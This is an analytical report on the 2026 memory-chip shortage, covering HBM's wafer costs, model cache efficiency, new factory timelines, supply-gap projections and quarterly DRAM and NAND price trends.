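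Part of the difference comes from the chips' design. An HBM chip has a far wider connection to the processor than an ordinary memory chip, and it needs room for thousands of vertical wires. Both take up area that could store data, so fewer gigabytes fit on a wafer.

Stacking causes further losses because one bad chip or bond can spoil the whole stack. If each layer had a 99% chance of coming out right, only 89% of twelve-layer stacks and 85% of sixteen-layer stacks would work. These losses multiply with the extra area. Suppose an HBM chip needs one and a half times as much area per gigabyte as ordinary memory, and only half as large a share of the chips ends up in working products. The manufacturer then uses three times as much wafer area for each gigabyte it sells. The memory makers do not publish their real losses, so this example only illustrates how a ratio of three can arise.

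A single Rubin processor, with 288 gigabytes of HBM, takes wafer capacity that could have produced 864 gigabytes of PC memory. That is enough for 54 PCs, while 288 gigabytes would equip only 18. The HBM in a whole rack displaces the memory of about 3,900 PCs. If the rack's low-power DRAM needs as much wafer area per gigabyte as PC memory does, it adds about 1,700 after Nvidia's cut, for a total of about 5,600.

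Because of the same three-to-one ratio, shifting wafers to HBM reduces the industry's total memory output. If a manufacturer that makes only conventional DRAM moves 10% of its wafers to HBM, it loses 10% of its conventional output and gains HBM equal to 3.3% of its former output. Its total output falls by 6.7%, although it processes as many wafers as before. At a ratio of four to one, the drop would be 7.5%. A manufacturer can make up for this by adding wafers or fitting more memory on each, but new factories take years to build.

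These comparisons assume that the factory would otherwise have made PC memory, which is not always true. If demand for HBM were lower, makers might have built less capacity or used the wafers for server memory. The ratio measures how much supply other buyers lose to HBM in the short run, when the number of wafers is roughly fixed, which is the situation Tan was describing.

### Could more efficient models end the shortage?

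The main objection to Tan's reasoning is that AI developers have found ways to use much less memory. Most of these methods reduce one of the factors in the cache formula. Llama 3 70B already uses one of these methods, grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same keys and values. Each layer stores only 8 sets of keys and values for its 64 heads, which makes the cache an eighth of the size. *How the memory for a million tokens shrank 150,000 times* (2026), by the software company three.dev, calculates how much memory a million tokens need in successive models.

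| Model | Year | Cache for one million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 65B | 2023 | 2.5 TB |
| Llama 2 70B | 2023 | 320 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 68.6 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2025 | 46.9 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 3.4 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2026 | 0.89 GB |

The 150,000 figure in the title exaggerates the recent progress because it starts from 130 terabytes, most of it for a temporary table that better software had made unnecessary by 2022. The cache itself shrank by a factor of nearly 3,000 in three years, which is still a very large reduction.

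DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the last model in the table, stores 890 bytes per token, compared with 327,680 for Llama 3 70B. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) attributes the latest fourfold reduction to two changes: several layers share one cache, and the model stores most of the cache's numbers in four bits, or half a byte, each. The developers report that the four-bit cache reduces quality only marginally. Other companies may not have reduced memory use as much. According to three.dev, there is no standard set of techniques that all models use, and most leading American developers do not publish their designs.

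Smaller number formats also work on weights. Storing both Llama's weights and its cache at four bits per number would reduce the weights to 35 gigabytes and the cache for a full-length conversation to 10.7. A Rubin processor could then serve 23 such conversations instead of three. Nvidia promotes its own four-bit format, and Elmeleegy lists half a dozen recent models available in it.

Another technique moves an agent's cache from HBM to cheaper CPU memory or solid-state drives while the agent waits for a program to finish, as it often must. This relieves HBM but increases demand for low-power DRAM and NAND flash, which are also scarce. Nvidia's system for storing caches on drives holds about 9,600 terabytes per rack, according to 卜.

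The usual reply is that savings make AI cheaper, so people use more of it, which economists call a rebound effect. If the rebound is large enough to raise total use of the resource, they call it the Jevons paradox, after the economist who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal consumption. DeepSeek's developers expect some effect of this kind, with lower costs bringing agents into wider use.

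The strength of this effect depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. Suppose a new technique halves both the memory needed for a query and the query's price. If elasticity is 1, the number of queries doubles and total memory use stays the same. At 0.5, queries rise by only 41% and memory use falls by 29%. At 1.2, queries rise by 130% and memory use grows by 15%.

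Direct estimates for AI are scarce, and the nearest ones do not favor the strong version of the argument. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) collects estimates of the elasticity of demand for rented cloud computing. An early estimate, for Amazon's service in 2013, was 1.2, but more recent studies found 0.63–0.94 for various groups of machines and about 0.5 in another setting. *State of AI* (2026) studied 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many different models. It found demand inelastic overall, with some signs of the Jevons paradox among cheap, fast models, which people had built into far more of their work.

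Memory is also only part of the cost of a query. If it made up 29% of the cost, as in the estimate for the Rubin rack, halving the memory cost would cut the total by less than 15%, which would bring in fewer new queries than halving the full price. The saving can be much larger in a shortage, though. When HBM capacity limits the number of users per processor, halving the cache lets nearly twice as many users share the same machine, which lowers each user's share of the cost of all its parts.

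Elasticity describes how people respond to a lower price when nothing else changes, but much else has changed in AI. The price of a million input tokens fell from $60 in 2020 to $0.10 in early 2026 for a model of similar or better quality, according to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026). Demand for memory grew over that period, but much of the growth came from better models and new uses, which would have raised demand at any price. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) gives a reason to expect further growth. As long as extra computing produces better answers, users of reasoning models have no natural point at which they will stop wanting more. But they may not be willing to pay for all the computing they want.

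DeepSeek's own models show another way savings disappear. V4.1-Flash needs 2.5 gigabytes less cache than V4-Flash for a conversation of a million tokens, but it has 552 billion weights, not counting a separate lookup memory, compared with 284 billion in V4-Flash. At half a byte each, the extra weights take up 134 gigabytes. A company would have to run more than 50 such conversations at once on each copy of the model before the new version saved any memory. Large services will do that easily, but smaller ones may not. DeepSeek used part of the saving to make the model better.

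The rebound argument is therefore plausible for AI as a whole, but cheaper queries alone probably would not cancel the savings. Whether memory demand keeps growing depends more on new uses, longer tasks and larger models, and on whether cloud providers keep paying for them. The risk to Tan's forecast is largely timing, since a developer can release a model with a quarter of the cache within months, while a memory maker has to commit to a factory years before it knows how much memory the models of 2028 will need.

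## Why can't memory makers build enough before 2028?

A new memory factory takes two to three years from approval to its first chips, and most of another year to reach full output. Makers can shorten this by a few months, but even with unlimited money, a factory approved in early 2026 could not produce much memory before 2028. Until then, extra supply has to come from factories already under construction and from changes to existing ones.

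### From a decision to full output

SK Hynix's M15X factory in Cheongju, South Korea, was built quickly by the industry's standards. SK Hynix approved more than 20 trillion won (about $15 billion) for it in April 2024, with the building due in November 2025. The company planned to start the first wafers in February 2026, according to Reuters' *SK Hynix speeds up new chip fab opening to meet memory demand* (2026). It expected to reach maximum capacity by the end of that year, according to 杨's *SK海力士 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 173.68 万亿韩元* ("SK Hynix reports net profit of 173.68 trillion won for the first three quarters") (2026). On that schedule, it takes 19 months from approval to finish the building, 22 to start the first wafers and 32 to reach full capacity.

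M15X had a head start. It stands beside an older SK Hynix factory, so power, water and trained staff were close by. The company had also announced the project in 2022, before pausing it during the slump.

A new site takes longer. SK Hynix chose Yongin, south of Seoul, in 2019, but a dispute over water supply then delayed the project. The board approved the first factory there in July 2024, with completion due in May 2027, as Asia Business Daily reported at the time. Construction began slightly early, in February 2025, because the city had sped up the permit, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix Breaks Ground on Phase 1 Fab at Yongin Cluster*. The first cleanroom is now due in February 2027, 31 months after the board's approval. Micron's New York site is taking even longer. The company announced it in October 2022, broke ground in January 2026, and expects the first finished wafer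 in 2030, according to a company presentation (Micron, 2026).

Constructing the building takes most of the time. A cleanroom needs constant air filtering, floors that barely vibrate, pipes for very pure water and dangerous gases, and enough power to supply a town. SK Hynix's current plans allow about two years between breaking ground and opening the first cleanroom. On Micron's June earnings call, chief executive Sanjay Mehrotra attributed the slow pace to long construction times worldwide, a shortage of skilled tradespeople, complicated permits, and the sites' need for more electricity (*$MU Micron Technology Q3 2026 Earnings Conference Call*, 2026). Micron had already said in December 2025 that cleanrooms were taking longer to build, probably in part because so many companies were building them at once.

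A finished cleanroom still has to be fitted with machines, which can take a long time. In January 2026, Micron agreed in principle to pay the Taiwanese chipmaker PSMC $1.8 billion for a factory in Tongluo with a 300,000-square-foot cleanroom, according to *Micron to buy PSMC’s Tongluo fab for $1.8B*. The factory was already built, but Micron didn't expect meaningful shipments until mid-2027, about 18 months later. Part of that time was for closing the deal. Micron then has to install and adjust its own machines, some of which have long waiting lists. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest patterns on the newest chips.

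Production is slow too. A wafer takes hundreds of steps and about three months to become finished chips. Customers then test samples in their own machines before they place large orders, a step called qualification. The yield, or share of chips that work, starts low and rises as engineers track down faults. Mehrotra said in September 2026 that production from a new factory starts to matter "a few quarters after initial output" (Swain, 2026, *Memory squeeze set to tighten through 2028, Micron says*). Buyers should therefore add six months or more to any date a maker gives for its first wafer.

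On the M15X timetable, a factory approved in January 2025 would start its first wafers in November 2026 and reach full capacity in September 2027. One approved in January 2026 would start in November 2027 and reach full capacity in September 2028. On the Yongin timetable, a factory approved in January 2026 would not have its first cleanroom until August 2028.

### The main projects and their dates

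The table lists the main factories in the order they are expected to start production. The dates for SK Hynix and Micron come from the companies. Samsung publishes less about its schedule, so most details about its factories come from the South Korean press.

| Factory | Maker and product | Construction began or due to begin | First output or cleanroom | Change during 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
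| M15X, Cheongju | SK Hynix, DRAM (mainly HBM) | 2024 | First wafers started February 2026 | – |
| Yongin 1 | SK Hynix, DRAM | February 2025 | First cleanroom February 2027 | Three months earlier |
| Tongluo, Taiwan | Micron, DRAM | Bought with a cleanroom | Meaningful shipments mid-2027 | About three months earlier |
| Idaho 1 | Micron, DRAM | 2023 | First wafer output mid-2027 | None |
| P5, Pyeongtaek | Samsung, DRAM | Main construction July 2026 | 2028 | About six months earlier |
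| Singapore | Micron, NAND flash | January 2026 | Second half of 2028 | – |
| Idaho 2 | Micron, DRAM | 2026 | First wafer output late 2028 | None |
| M17, Cheongju | SK Hynix, NAND flash | February 2027 | First cleanroom December 2028 | Approved in August |
| Yongin 2 | SK Hynix, DRAM | July 2027 | First cleanroom June 2029 | Approved in August |
| New York 1 | Micron, DRAM | January 2026 | First wafer output 2030 | Foundations over three months early |
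| P5 Fab 2, Pyeongtaek | Samsung, DRAM | July 2026 | No published date | Start moved from early 2027 |

M15X is the only factory on the list that could reach full capacity before 2027. Three more start up in 2027, but none will reach full capacity that year. Yongin 1 will eventually have six cleanrooms, but only one opens in February 2027, and SK Hynix will be spending on the rest until the end of 2030. Work on the main structure of the building's second phase was not due to start until August 2026, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK hynix to Begin Construction of Phase 2 of Yongin Fab 1*.

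Every changed date in the table moved earlier, by about six months at most. That can bring a factory forward from late 2028 to mid-2028, but not to 2026. Samsung's plans changed most. It had intended to build P5 and P5 Fab 2 one after the other but switched to building them together at the government's request, according to TrendForce's *Memory Giants Race Ahead* (2026), which cites the Korean magazine Sisa Journal. Together, they should have about as much capacity as Samsung's four existing Pyeongtaek factories. Borecraft's *Samsung expands DRAM production capacity*, a blog post that cites the Seoul Economic Daily, puts their combined cost at more than 160 trillion won.

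New HBM also needs packaging plants, where makers stack and connect the chips. Micron expects its plant in Singapore to contribute from the first half of 2027. SK Hynix plans to finish its P&T7 plant in Cheongju by the end of 2027, Edaily reported.

Memory makers are spending more. SK Hynix planned to invest at least 40 trillion won (about $30 billion) in capacity in 2026, up from roughly 30 trillion in 2025, according to *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026). In August it approved 54.3 trillion won for Yongin 2 and M17, part of a long-term plan to spend 600 trillion won in Yongin and 100 trillion in Cheongju (Evertiq, 2026). Micron raised its budget for fiscal 2026, which ended in early September, from about $20 billion to about $27 billion. It then planned to spend about $25 billion in the first half of fiscal 2027 and more than that in the second half,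 according to *美光电话会* ("Micron's earnings call") (鲍, 2026). In July, Micron also raised its planned US investment to more than $250 billion through 2035 (Micron, 2026).

Much of this money will not produce any memory for years. Most of Micron's spending increase for fiscal 2027 is for buildings, and the 31 trillion won budget for Yongin 1 does not include the machines. There can therefore be a severe shortage in 2027 even if spending rises sharply in 2026.

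### Getting more from existing factories

Makers can raise output without a new building by moving to a finer manufacturing process, which fits more bits on each wafer. This was the main source of growth in 2026. Micron expected its newest DRAM process, 1-gamma, to produce most of its DRAM bits by the second half of the year, and SK Hynix was moving to its equivalent, 1c. For NAND flash, makers stack more layers of cells on the chip. SK Hynix planned to have more than half of its South Korean NAND capacity on a 321-layer design by the end of 2026.

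If a new process yields 30% more bits per wafer and a maker converts half its wafers in a year, its output rises by 15%, minus what it loses while the machines are out of use. It can convert the other half the next year, but after that it needs another new process. Micron's next processes for DRAM and NAND flash are not due to start volume production until the second half of 2027.

Each new process also tends to bring a smaller gain than the one before. A DRAM cell stores charge in a tiny capacitor, which becomes harder to build as it gets narrower because it still has to hold enough charge for the chip to read. Finer patterns need more steps and more machines, which take up cleanroom space, so a factory that converts to a new process may handle fewer wafers unless it gets more floor space. Samsung and SK Hynix said in October that complex processes limited how quickly higher spending could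 increase supply, according to Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years*.

Memory makers can also switch cleanroom space from NAND flash to DRAM, and Mehrotra said in June that they were doing so. This is faster than building new cleanrooms, but the two kinds of chip need different machines. It also makes NAND flash scarcer while AI data centers are buying more of it.

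Older DRAM lines offer a little extra capacity. Micron is expanding Fab 6, a factory in Virginia, and TrendForce expects it to start 1.5 times as many wafers per month by the end of 2027 as in mid-2026. Fab 6 makes DDR4, the previous standard for PC and server memory, and Micron intends the chips for cars, industry, medical devices and defense. TrendForce regards the expansion mainly as a shift of production within Micron, and it is unlikely to make DDR4 much cheaper for PC owners.

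Makers can also move wafers from HBM back to conventional DRAM. This raises total output because HBM takes about three times as much wafer area per bit. If a maker with 20% of its wafers in HBM moved a quarter of those wafers back, its conventional output would rise by about 6% and its total output by about 4%. But its HBM output would fall by 25%, which would immediately affect Nvidia and the cloud providers.

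Profit would have favored moving wafers from HBM to conventional DRAM in 2026, since HBM was earning Micron a lower margin. A large rise in HBM prices for 2027 narrowed the difference, 鲍 reported. But makers had already promised much of their HBM to customers, and they did not want to lose Nvidia's business to a rival. Mehrotra said Micron was keeping its share of the HBM market close to its share of the whole DRAM market, partly so that it could keep supplying makers of phones, PCs and cars. Micron also expects HBM demand to grow faster than demand for conventional DRAM until 2028, which would shift wafers toward HBM.

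### Could Chinese makers fill the gap?

China has one large DRAM maker, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), and one large NAND flash maker, Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC). Both have reasons to expand that have little to do with world memory prices, because the Chinese government wants the country to depend less on foreign chips.

CXMT applied at the end of 2025 to raise 29.5 billion yuan (about $4.2 billion) by selling shares in Shanghai, partly to upgrade its production lines. According to its prospectus, it had about 4% of world DRAM sales in the second quarter of 2025. YMTC has a larger share of the NAND flash market than CXMT has of DRAM. In September 2025 it set up a company with 20.7 billion yuan in capital to build a third factory in Wuhan, where production is expected to start in 2027.

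American trade restrictions slow both companies. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of equipment for making DRAM with features of 18 nanometers or less and NAND flash with 128 or more layers. It put YMTC on its Entity List that December, so suppliers need a license to sell it American technology. The Netherlands has not allowed ASML to sell EUV machines to China. CXMT can make modern DRAM without them, but it needs more steps to print the finest patterns, which raises costs and lowers yields. In December 2024, the United States extended its controls to HBM and to more of the equipment used to make it.

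Another American law discourages companies outside China from buying Chinese memory. From December 2027, federal agencies may not buy electronics that contain chips from CXMT or YMTC. A PC company that sells to the US government would have to make separate versions of its products or avoid Chinese memory. It could still use Chinese memory in PCs sold in other countries, and any Chinese phone maker that switches to CXMT leaves more Samsung memory for everyone else. The restrictions therefore reduce the effect of Chinese expansion on the world market but don't eliminate it.

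CXMT's small size is the bigger limit for DRAM. If a maker with 4% of the market grows by 50% in a year instead of 25%, it raises world supply growth by only one percentage point. CXMT may have a larger share of bits than of sales, because its memory has tended to be cheaper, but even an 8% share would add only two points. Chinese output could help makers of inexpensive PCs and phones well before 2028, but it is unlikely to end a worldwide shortage by then and will do little directly for buyers of the most advanced HBM.

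### When would supply catch up?

The date when the gap closes depends on its present size and on the difference between the growth rates of supply and demand. After *n* years, the share of demand that makers can meet is

starting share × ((1 + supply growth) ÷ (1 + demand growth))ⁿ

None of these numbers is certain. For supply, Micron expected industry DRAM shipments to grow by a low-to-mid-20s percentage in 2026. 董 (2026) reported in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* ("Demand is twice supply! SK Hynix's earnings call") that SK Hynix forecast growth of around 25% in "achievable" DRAM demand in 2027. The word "achievable" suggests that the forecast covers only the demand that makers can meet, which would make it an estimate of supply. Song (2026) reported a projection that demand for DRAM and NAND flash would grow by an average of 19% a year through 2030.

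The size of the gap is harder to estimate. SK Hynix said in October that customers wanted more than twice as much as it could supply, but those requests probably include some double ordering. Daishin Securities' estimates imply a gap of nearly 8% for DRAM in 2026, without counting the shortage that already existed. A gap of 10%, with makers meeting 90% of demand in 2026, is therefore a reasonable starting point, though it may well be too small.

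If supply grew by 25% a year and demand by 19%, makers would meet 94.5% of demand in 2027, 99.3% in 2028 and 104.3% in 2029. The table shows the first year supply would meet all demand in this case and some others.

| Yearly supply growth | Yearly demand growth | Makers meet 95% of demand in 2026 | 90% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | 19% | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
| 25% | 19% | 2028 | 2029 | 2031 |
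| 22% | 19% | 2029 | 2031 | 2035 |
| 25% | 22% | 2029 | 2031 | 2036 |
| 25% | 25% | Never | Never | Never |

Starting from 90%, three extra points of supply growth would close the gap in 2028 instead of 2029, while three fewer would delay that to 2031. Faster growth at CXMT might add one point, and even that would be enough to close the gap in 2028. Forecasts of memory demand are commonly off by more than any of these differences.

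The main case is probably too optimistic, because growth will vary from year to year. Micron said in September that it expected supply to be much tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026, so it must expect demand to grow faster than supply. If demand grew by 30% in both years and supply by 25%, makers would meet only 83% of demand in 2028. If demand growth then returned to 19%, supply would catch up in 2032.

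Weaker demand would ease the shortage much faster than a new factory could. If demand grew by 10% in 2027 and supply by 25%, the gap would close that year, and the new factories would then add to a surplus, as new factories have in past gluts.

NAND flash has a smaller gap but slower supply growth. The 2.5% shortfall in Daishin's estimates would take three years to close if supply grew 20% a year and demand grew 19%. SK Hynix expected supply to grow only in the high teens in 2027, and at 18% the gap would widen slightly.

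These calculations treat demand as the amount of memory customers would buy at roughly normal prices. High prices make some customers buy less memory or none, so sales always end up matching supply. The calculations therefore estimate when memory will be plentiful at tolerable prices, and prices could stop rising before then.

### Are the makers holding back supply?

Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron control most of the DRAM market, and critics suspect them of keeping supply short to earn more. Samsung and SK Hynix (then called Hynix) pleaded guilty in the United States in 2005 to fixing DRAM prices between 1999 and 2002. Micron also took part but avoided prosecution by cooperating. Buyers sued all three again in 2018 over alleged production limits, but American courts dismissed the case because the companies could have behaved the same way without colluding.

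Limiting output could be profitable for a large memory maker even without collusion. Suppose a company with a third of the market raises its output by 3%, which increases total supply by 1%. If the price elasticity of demand is 0.3, the price has to fall by about 3.3% for buyers to take the extra memory, and the company's revenue drops slightly. At an elasticity of 0.5, the price falls by 2% and revenue rises by about 1%. Memory prices have risen steeply in response to a modest shortfall, so demand is probably quite inelastic in the short run. A large maker may therefore have little reason to expand output quickly.

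The makers' finances also fit this explanation. SK Hynix's operating profit in the third quarter of 2026 was 83.3 trillion won, about twice its minimum investment for the whole year. It planned to return 100 trillion won to shareholders, although Ganglani notes that much of the money came from one-off gains on its stake in Kioxia, a Japanese maker of NAND flash. Micron's investment budget for fiscal 2026 was about 20% of its revenue, down from about 37% the year before. Micron promised investors in December, June and July that it would stay "disciplined", which in this industry usually means not building too much.

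In October, *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reported that makers "continue to restrict shipments", and cited industry sources who expect DRAM supply from the leading makers to fall by 30–50% for two to three quarters. It is hard to believe that total output will fall that much while M15X is filling up and SK Hynix expects the market to grow by around 25%. The sources may have been describing what remains for smaller buyers after the largest customers have taken the volumes in their long-term agreements. A module maker in Taipei would face much the same shortage in either case, but this explanation doesn't require memory makers to leave machines idle.

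To hold back chips deliberately, makers would have to run their factories below capacity or let unsold stock pile up. Micron's accounts show that its inventory instead fell from 126 days' worth at the end of November 2025 to 120 days' worth at the end of May 2026, and its DRAM stocks were lower than that. Makers also moved up the schedules for several factories in 2026, which would tend to shorten a shortage. Micron's investment fell as a share of revenue largely because revenue rose 3.5-fold, and no company could have increased its factory spending that quickly. SK Hynix expected its investment to increase considerably again in 2027.

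Long-term agreements also weaken the case for restraint, because they commit makers to deliver fixed volumes. A maker that held back alone would risk losing customers to the other two or to CXMT.

The charge is more convincing for the years before the shortage. The makers cut investment in 2022 and 2023, when they were losing money, which is one reason so few cleanrooms were ready in 2026. SK Hynix originally planned to finish M15X in early 2025, several months before the worst of the shortage began. Cutting investment was a sensible response to a glut, and almost nobody foresaw how much memory AI would need. Still, the industry chose to build less, and it could do so again. Borecraft describes Samsung's "Shell First" approach as putting up the building early and installing the machines later. This lets Samsung respond faster if demand stays strong, or leave the cleanrooms empty in 2028 if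 prices start to fall.

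## How did prices and supply develop during 2026?

Memory became more expensive in every quarter of 2026. In the fourth quarter, contract prices for both conventional DRAM and NAND flash were on track to reach about four times their level a year earlier. Most of the increase came before July. Prices then rose more slowly, partly because PC and phone makers could hardly pay more. By late November some NAND flash was getting cheaper, but DRAM was still scarce.

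### Contract prices by quarter

TrendForce's early price forecasts for 2026 were far too low. It sharply raised its first-quarter forecast for conventional DRAM on the eve of Tan's talk, but even the new forecast was slightly low. Prices rose by 93–98%, according to TrendForce's *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026). In March, TrendForce raised its NAND flash forecast for the second time, to an increase of 85–90%, as SemiMedia's *TrendForce sees NAND flash revenue jump on AI demand* reported. Most suppliers' average prices still exceeded expectations, according to TrendForce's *Combined Revenue of Top Five Global NAND Flash Suppliers Rose by 83.7%* (2026).

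For the second quarter, TrendForce's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026) forecast that contract prices would rise a further 58–63% for DRAM and 70–75% for NAND flash. Revenue figures suggest that both forecasts were about right. DRAM revenue rose 59.5%, mostly because of higher prices, according to Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026). The combined revenue of the five largest NAND flash brands rose 77%, according to TrendForce's *Combined Revenue of Top Five NAND Flash Brands Rises 77% QoQ* (2026). Cloud providers had become more willing to accept price increases, and other customers followed to keep their allocations.

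Price increases slowed in the third quarter. In July, TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) forecast increases of 13–18% for DRAM and 10–15% for NAND flash. By October, TrendForce's estimate for DRAM was unchanged and its estimate for NAND flash was apparently 13–18%, though Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) puts the higher number first in that range. Choi's independent report for Counterpoint, *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record* (2026), supports that NAND estimate, finding that the average price per bit rose by about 16%.

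TrendForce may have underestimated DRAM prices in that quarter. Barclays put the rise in contract prices at 24% for DDR4 and 20% for DDR5, according to TechRadar's *RAM is getting pricier than ever, with DDR4 up 24%*. *Memory prices defy cooling hopes as AI demand drives fresh 3Q26 hikes* (Li, 2026) reported that in July suppliers had signaled increases of around 30%, but this was an opening demand in a negotiation rather than a final price.

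TrendForce forecast that conventional DRAM prices would rise 10–15% in the fourth quarter, and it kept that forecast. It first forecast a 15–20% rise for NAND flash but cut this to 8–13% in November, according to 권 (2026), in *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족* ("Mixed outlook for next year's memory market"). On 2 December, it expected the average selling price of NAND flash to rise only slightly in the quarter, according to Yicai's *机构：第三季度全球前五大NAND Flash品牌商营收季增25.2%，AI需求成核心引擎* (2026) ("Top five NAND flash brands' revenue up 25.2% in the third quarter").

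The table shows these changes as an index, with the average contract price in the fourth quarter of 2025 set at 100. It uses the midpoint of TrendForce's latest range for each quarter. The first-quarter DRAM figure is a realized increase, the third-quarter figures are estimates, and the rest are forecasts.

| Quarter | DRAM: latest range | DRAM index | NAND flash: latest range | NAND flash index |
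|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | – | 100 | – | 100 |
| Q1 2026 | 93–98% (realized) | 196 | 85–90% (forecast) | 188 |
| Q2 2026 | 58–63% (forecast) | 314 | 70–75% (forecast) | 323 |
| Q3 2026 | 13–18% (estimate) | 362 | 13–18% (estimate) | 374 |
| Q4 2026 | 10–15% (forecast) | 408 | 8–13% (forecast) | 413 |

The bottom of every range would give about 380 for both kinds of memory by the end of the year, and the top would give about 440. DRAM contract prices had already risen by 45–50% in the last quarter of 2025, according to TrendForce's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026), so conventional DRAM costs about six times as much as it did in the summer of 2025.

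Revenue is a rough check on the index. DRAM industry revenue rose from $53.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025 to $192.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a factor of 3.6, the same as the index. The match is partly luck, because makers also shipped more memory while HBM prices held down the average price, and the two effects offset each other. Revenue for the five largest NAND flash brands rose from $21.2 billion to $86.3 billion, a factor of 4.1. Prices rose by a factor of 3.7, so these brands may have sold about 9% more memory.

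### Why slower increases did not mean relief

On the index above, memory that cost $100 at the end of 2025 rose by $96 to $196 in the first quarter, a record increase. The "slow" rise expected in the fourth quarter would take the price from $362 to $408. This would add about $45, nearly half as much as the first-quarter rise, because the smaller percentage increase applies to a much higher price.

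Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026) reports that TrendForce gives two reasons for the slowdown in price rises. Price ceilings in long-term agreements cover nearly half of all the memory that customers buy, and PC and phone makers are close to the most they can pay. Neither increases the supply of memory. Ceilings also shift more of the shortage's effects onto buyers without them. If prices could rise by only 5% on half of all purchases, by value, and the average rise was 12.5%, prices on the other half would have to rise by 20%.

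Supply did improve in the third quarter, however. TrendForce estimated that DRAM prices, including HBM, rose by 8–13%, while revenue rose by 24.5%. If both figures are right, makers sold 10–15% more memory than in the second quarter, although a shift toward more expensive products could account for part of that increase. TrendForce expected shipments to grow again in the fourth quarter as makers added capacity and moved to finer processes. Most buyers noticed little improvement because cloud providers that had just signed long-term agreements placed extra orders for server modules. Those orders were the main reason contract prices rose in the third quarter.

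### Spot and retail prices

Spot prices twice suggested that the shortage might be ending. The first time was in the spring, when the spot price of DDR4 fell for the first time in nearly a year, and some 32-gigabyte DDR5 kits on Amazon dropped by as much as 30%, according to Tom's Hardware's *DDR4 spot prices fall for first time in nearly a year*. A DDR5 chip fell to about $37.20. (The article gives its capacity as 16 gigabytes, but the price fits a 16-gigabit chip, which holds 2 gigabytes.)

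PC Gamer's *TrendForce says DDR5 RAM kit prices have fallen sharply* questioned the retail drop because the price of one 32-gigabyte Kingston kit had only fluctuated between about $515 and $657 since February. TrendForce also regarded the fall as a short-term correction among consumers, and it was right. DDR5 modules reached record spot prices in July (Han, 2026, *DDR5 module spot prices hit record highs*). On 27 November, a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip cost $60.33, 62% more than in the spring.

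Spot prices weakened again in November. Sellers cut prices to clear their stock while buyers waited for further falls, according to *D램·낸드 현물가격 약세…값 내려도 구매자 '관망'* ("DRAM and NAND spot prices weaken, but buyers hold off") (서, 2026). At the end of the month, DDR4 and DDR5 chip prices each fell less than 1% from the previous reading, and the price of a 512-gigabit NAND flash chip fell 3.2%, 권 reported.

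This time, one kind of memory also became cheaper outside the spot market. The price of the basic NAND flash used in memory cards and USB drives fell for the first time in 23 months, according to Edaily's *낸드값 23개월 만에 꺾였다…D램 상승폭도 둔화* (2026) ("NAND prices fall for the first time in 23 months as DRAM gains slow"). This is presumably a monthly contract price, because the same report says PC DRAM rose for an eighth month in a row, to a new record, while the spot price of PC DRAM was falling. Edaily attributes the drop in NAND flash to customers switching to other types because this type had become too expensive and too hard to get, so the lower price is weak evidence of plentiful supply.

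### Who went short

Memory makers served data centers first. In April, TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026) reported that the makers' DRAM stocks were at floor level and that second-tier phone brands were short of supply. By the end of June, the shortage had spread from HBM and premium DRAM to almost every kind of memory, according to *Memory suppliers lock down buyers as contract prices continue surging in 2H26* (Han, 2026).

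PC makers received the volumes that suppliers had promised them for 2026, but many had secured only 50–70% of what they wanted. Phone makers' DRAM allocations were still tight in October, even though they were making fewer phones, according to 蘇 (2026), in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* ("Memory prices surge again as DRAM and NAND rise together in the fourth quarter").

Server buyers had priority but still could not get enough memory. Customers wanted more low-capacity modules for ordinary servers, and makers shifted production toward these modules but were short of components and of packaging and testing capacity. TrendForce expected demand for data-center solid-state drives, measured in bits, to grow by more than 80% in 2026. Makers had already committed most of the extra supply, which left little on the open market.

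Smaller buyers can lose much of their supply even while total output grows, which would explain the 30–50% drop in DRAM supply that Han's sources predicted in October. Suppose total output grows from 100 units to 105, while the largest customers raise their purchases from 75 units to 88. Everyone else then gets 17 units instead of 25, a drop of 32%.

Long-term agreements make such a squeeze plausible. Samsung's agreements with the biggest data center companies cover 60–70% of its total capacity, according to The News International's *Samsung sees chip shortage lasting until 2028* (2026). Module makers, smaller electronics companies and second-tier phone brands must compete for the rest.

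Some buyers turned to the smaller Taiwanese suppliers Nanya, Winbond and PSMC, which still make the older kinds of DRAM that the three large makers are abandoning. Nanya's revenue rose from $1.55 billion in the first quarter to $4.18 billion in the third. But the three Taiwanese companies together had only about 3% of DRAM revenue in the third quarter, so they could not fill much of the gap. On the spot market in late November, DDR4 cost about 40% more per bit than its successor, DDR5.

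### What the shortage did to PC and phone makers

The shortage hurt Samsung's phone business but helped its chip business. In the second quarter, its mobile division lost 700 billion won (about $480 million), its first quarterly loss on record, The News International reported. Its chip division earned an operating profit of 89.2 trillion won ($61.7 billion) that quarter, more than five times what it had earned in the last quarter of 2025. Phone brands that don't make chips had no such profit to offset any losses.

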